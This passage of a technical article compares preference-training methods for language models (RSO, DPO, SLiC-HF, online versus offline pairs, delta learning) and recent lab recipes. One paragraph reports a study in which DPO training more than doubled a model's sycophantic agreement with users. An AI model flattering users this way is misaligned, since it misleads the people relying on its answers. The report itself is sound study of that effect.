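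One variant of RSO replaces each reward with its percentile $P$ among the responses to the same prompt and accepts a response with probability $\exp((P-1)/\tau)$. This removes the efficiency problem because percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average acceptance rate is about $\tau(1 - e^{-1/\tau})$ for every prompt, or 10% at $\tau = 0.1$, however large the reward gaps are. However, the rule ignores how much better the best response is than the others, so the accepted responses don't follow the target policy.

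The table shows how much adding a component to plain DPO, and to DPO with length normalization, changed the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points. Each figure averages four win rates, from two judges each with and without a length correction.

| Added component | To plain DPO | To length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
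| Cross-entropy on the preferred answer | – | −2.26 |

The four figures behind the +0.09 range from −1.94 to +1.08, and a single win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points. So rejection sampling had no detectable effect, and Zhao, Winata and colleagues left it out of their final method. This result comes from only one model and one benchmark, but it fits the dialogue results in the RSO paper, where selection also added little once the pairs came from the model itself. The drop from the cross-entropy term is another reason to be cautious about SLiC-HF's regularizer, at least for a model that already has good instruction training.

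### New pairs at every training step

Guo and colleagues went further than repeated rounds. At every training step, their method samples two responses per prompt from the current model, asks another language model which is better, and updates on that pair with an ordinary preference loss. They tried the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, and their SLiC is the normalized hinge. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in the family, and the much larger PaLM 2-L labeled the pairs. The offline versions trained on the human-labeled dataset. Human raters then compared the TL;DR summaries from the two versions:

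| Loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality, online and offline (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

The SLiC percentages match 45 wins, 17 ties and 1 loss in 63 comparisons, a very lopsided result from a small test. The three online versions are close in quality, while the offline versions differ more.

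Guo and colleagues, however, used an odd setting for SLiC, a slope of 0.002, which corresponds to a margin of 500 in log likelihood. With short summaries, the preferred one would hardly ever lead by that much, so the hinge loss almost never fell to zero. Rafailov and colleagues had found that a model can degenerate when every pair keeps its full weight. This may have happened to offline SLiC, so tuning may partly explain why it did worse. Online training helps protect against degeneration, because any bad text the model starts to produce appears in the next batch of samples and can lose the comparison.

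A larger problem is that the online and offline versions also had different labelers. The online advantage disappeared when Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with smaller models. In Gemini Pro's judgments, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with labels from PaLM 2-L, 47% with labels from the mid-sized PaLM 2-S, and 36% with labels from a model the size of the policy. Human raters scored that last version about the same as offline DPO (3.41 against 3.46). Fresh samples didn't make up for poor labels, so the 71% can't be attributed to online sampling alone. Tang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because it used the same loss and the same kind of labels on both sides, and it also favored online training.

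The choice of loss still matters when the samples are fresh. Calandriello and colleagues compared several losses in online training on summarization, searching over regularization strengths for each. IPO and a variant of it consistently beat the rest, including DPO, SLiC and a reinforcement learning baseline. The RSO paper's conclusion that the source of the pairs matters more than the loss is therefore a fair summary of the tests with fixed pairs, but it doesn't hold in general.

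### How laboratories make preference pairs now

Several recent model reports describe methods of this kind. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on Mistral's small open models, describes online DPO that samples two responses from the current model at a temperature of 0.7 and ranks them with a reward model. The Mistral team found this significantly better than both the SFT model and offline DPO. They considered it particularly useful against defects such as answers that never end, a kind of fault that would never appear in a fixed dataset.

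*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop with soft labels. The reward model gives a probability $p$ that the first response is better, and the loss weights both directions by it:

$$-\,p \log \sigma(\beta\rho) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

The target score gap $\beta\rho$ is therefore 0.2 for a 55% preference and 2.9 for a 95% preference, whereas SLiC-HF and RSO use hard labels that don't distinguish between the two.

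Some methods still sample from the SFT model in a single round when generating new samples during training is too expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for agents that carry out research tasks over many steps. The SFT model attempted each task several times, a strong language model scored the attempts, and each of the top two was paired with each of the bottom two. The model was then trained with DPO on about 21,000 such pairs. This is SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank recipe with a different loss and labeler.

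#### Pairs from other models

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, is the strongest counterexample to sampling near the current model. Its developers built pairs by "delta learning", which assumes that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. Some high-quality responses that no longer helped as targets for supervised fine-tuning became useful again in DPO when paired with much worse ones. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

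Neither response in such a pair comes from the model in training, which makes these poor pairs by RSO's reasoning. The recipe still works, plausibly because the preferred responses come from a stronger model and can teach the trained model things it would rarely write itself, which rejection sampling can't do. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives some support to this explanation, with a simplified model in which frequent high-quality responses strengthen DPO's gradient.

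Pairs sampled far from the trained model can also teach it unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was trained with DPO on 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 open models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the delta pairs alone.

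Relying on one pair of generators also seems to be a limitation. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 0.55% across seven benchmarks when one pair of models wrote the data, 0.79% with a few pairs and 1.45% with more. Most of the increase from 0.79% to 1.45% came from a single benchmark, so the trend is only suggestive.

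#### Offline losses beside reinforcement learning

Offline pairwise training remains common in open models, usually as one stage among several. Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert also lists SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as 2025 models with a DPO stage, and LFM2's pairs included some freshly sampled responses. These recipes use DPO's logistic loss or a related loss, and do not appear to use the hinge loss. Most of the labels now come from strong language models instead of people.

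Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He thinks most large labs have the engineering capacity to use methods that can produce better models, and that DPO helps most when the training data come from many different teacher models. DPO became popular because it is simple, and his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with lowering the barrier to entry. A lab that already runs reward models and large sampling jobs gains little from that.

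Newer methods also learn from the current model's own responses without preference pairs. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the model writes a response and a teacher model supplies a signal for every token. This method raised the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while reinforcement learning from human feedback reached 80.7 in 160 steps. The two methods scored about the same on creative writing, at 71.0 and 71.2. A preference pair gives one bit of information about two whole responses, so a model can plausibly learn much more from the same sample with a signal for each token, if a good enough teacher exists.
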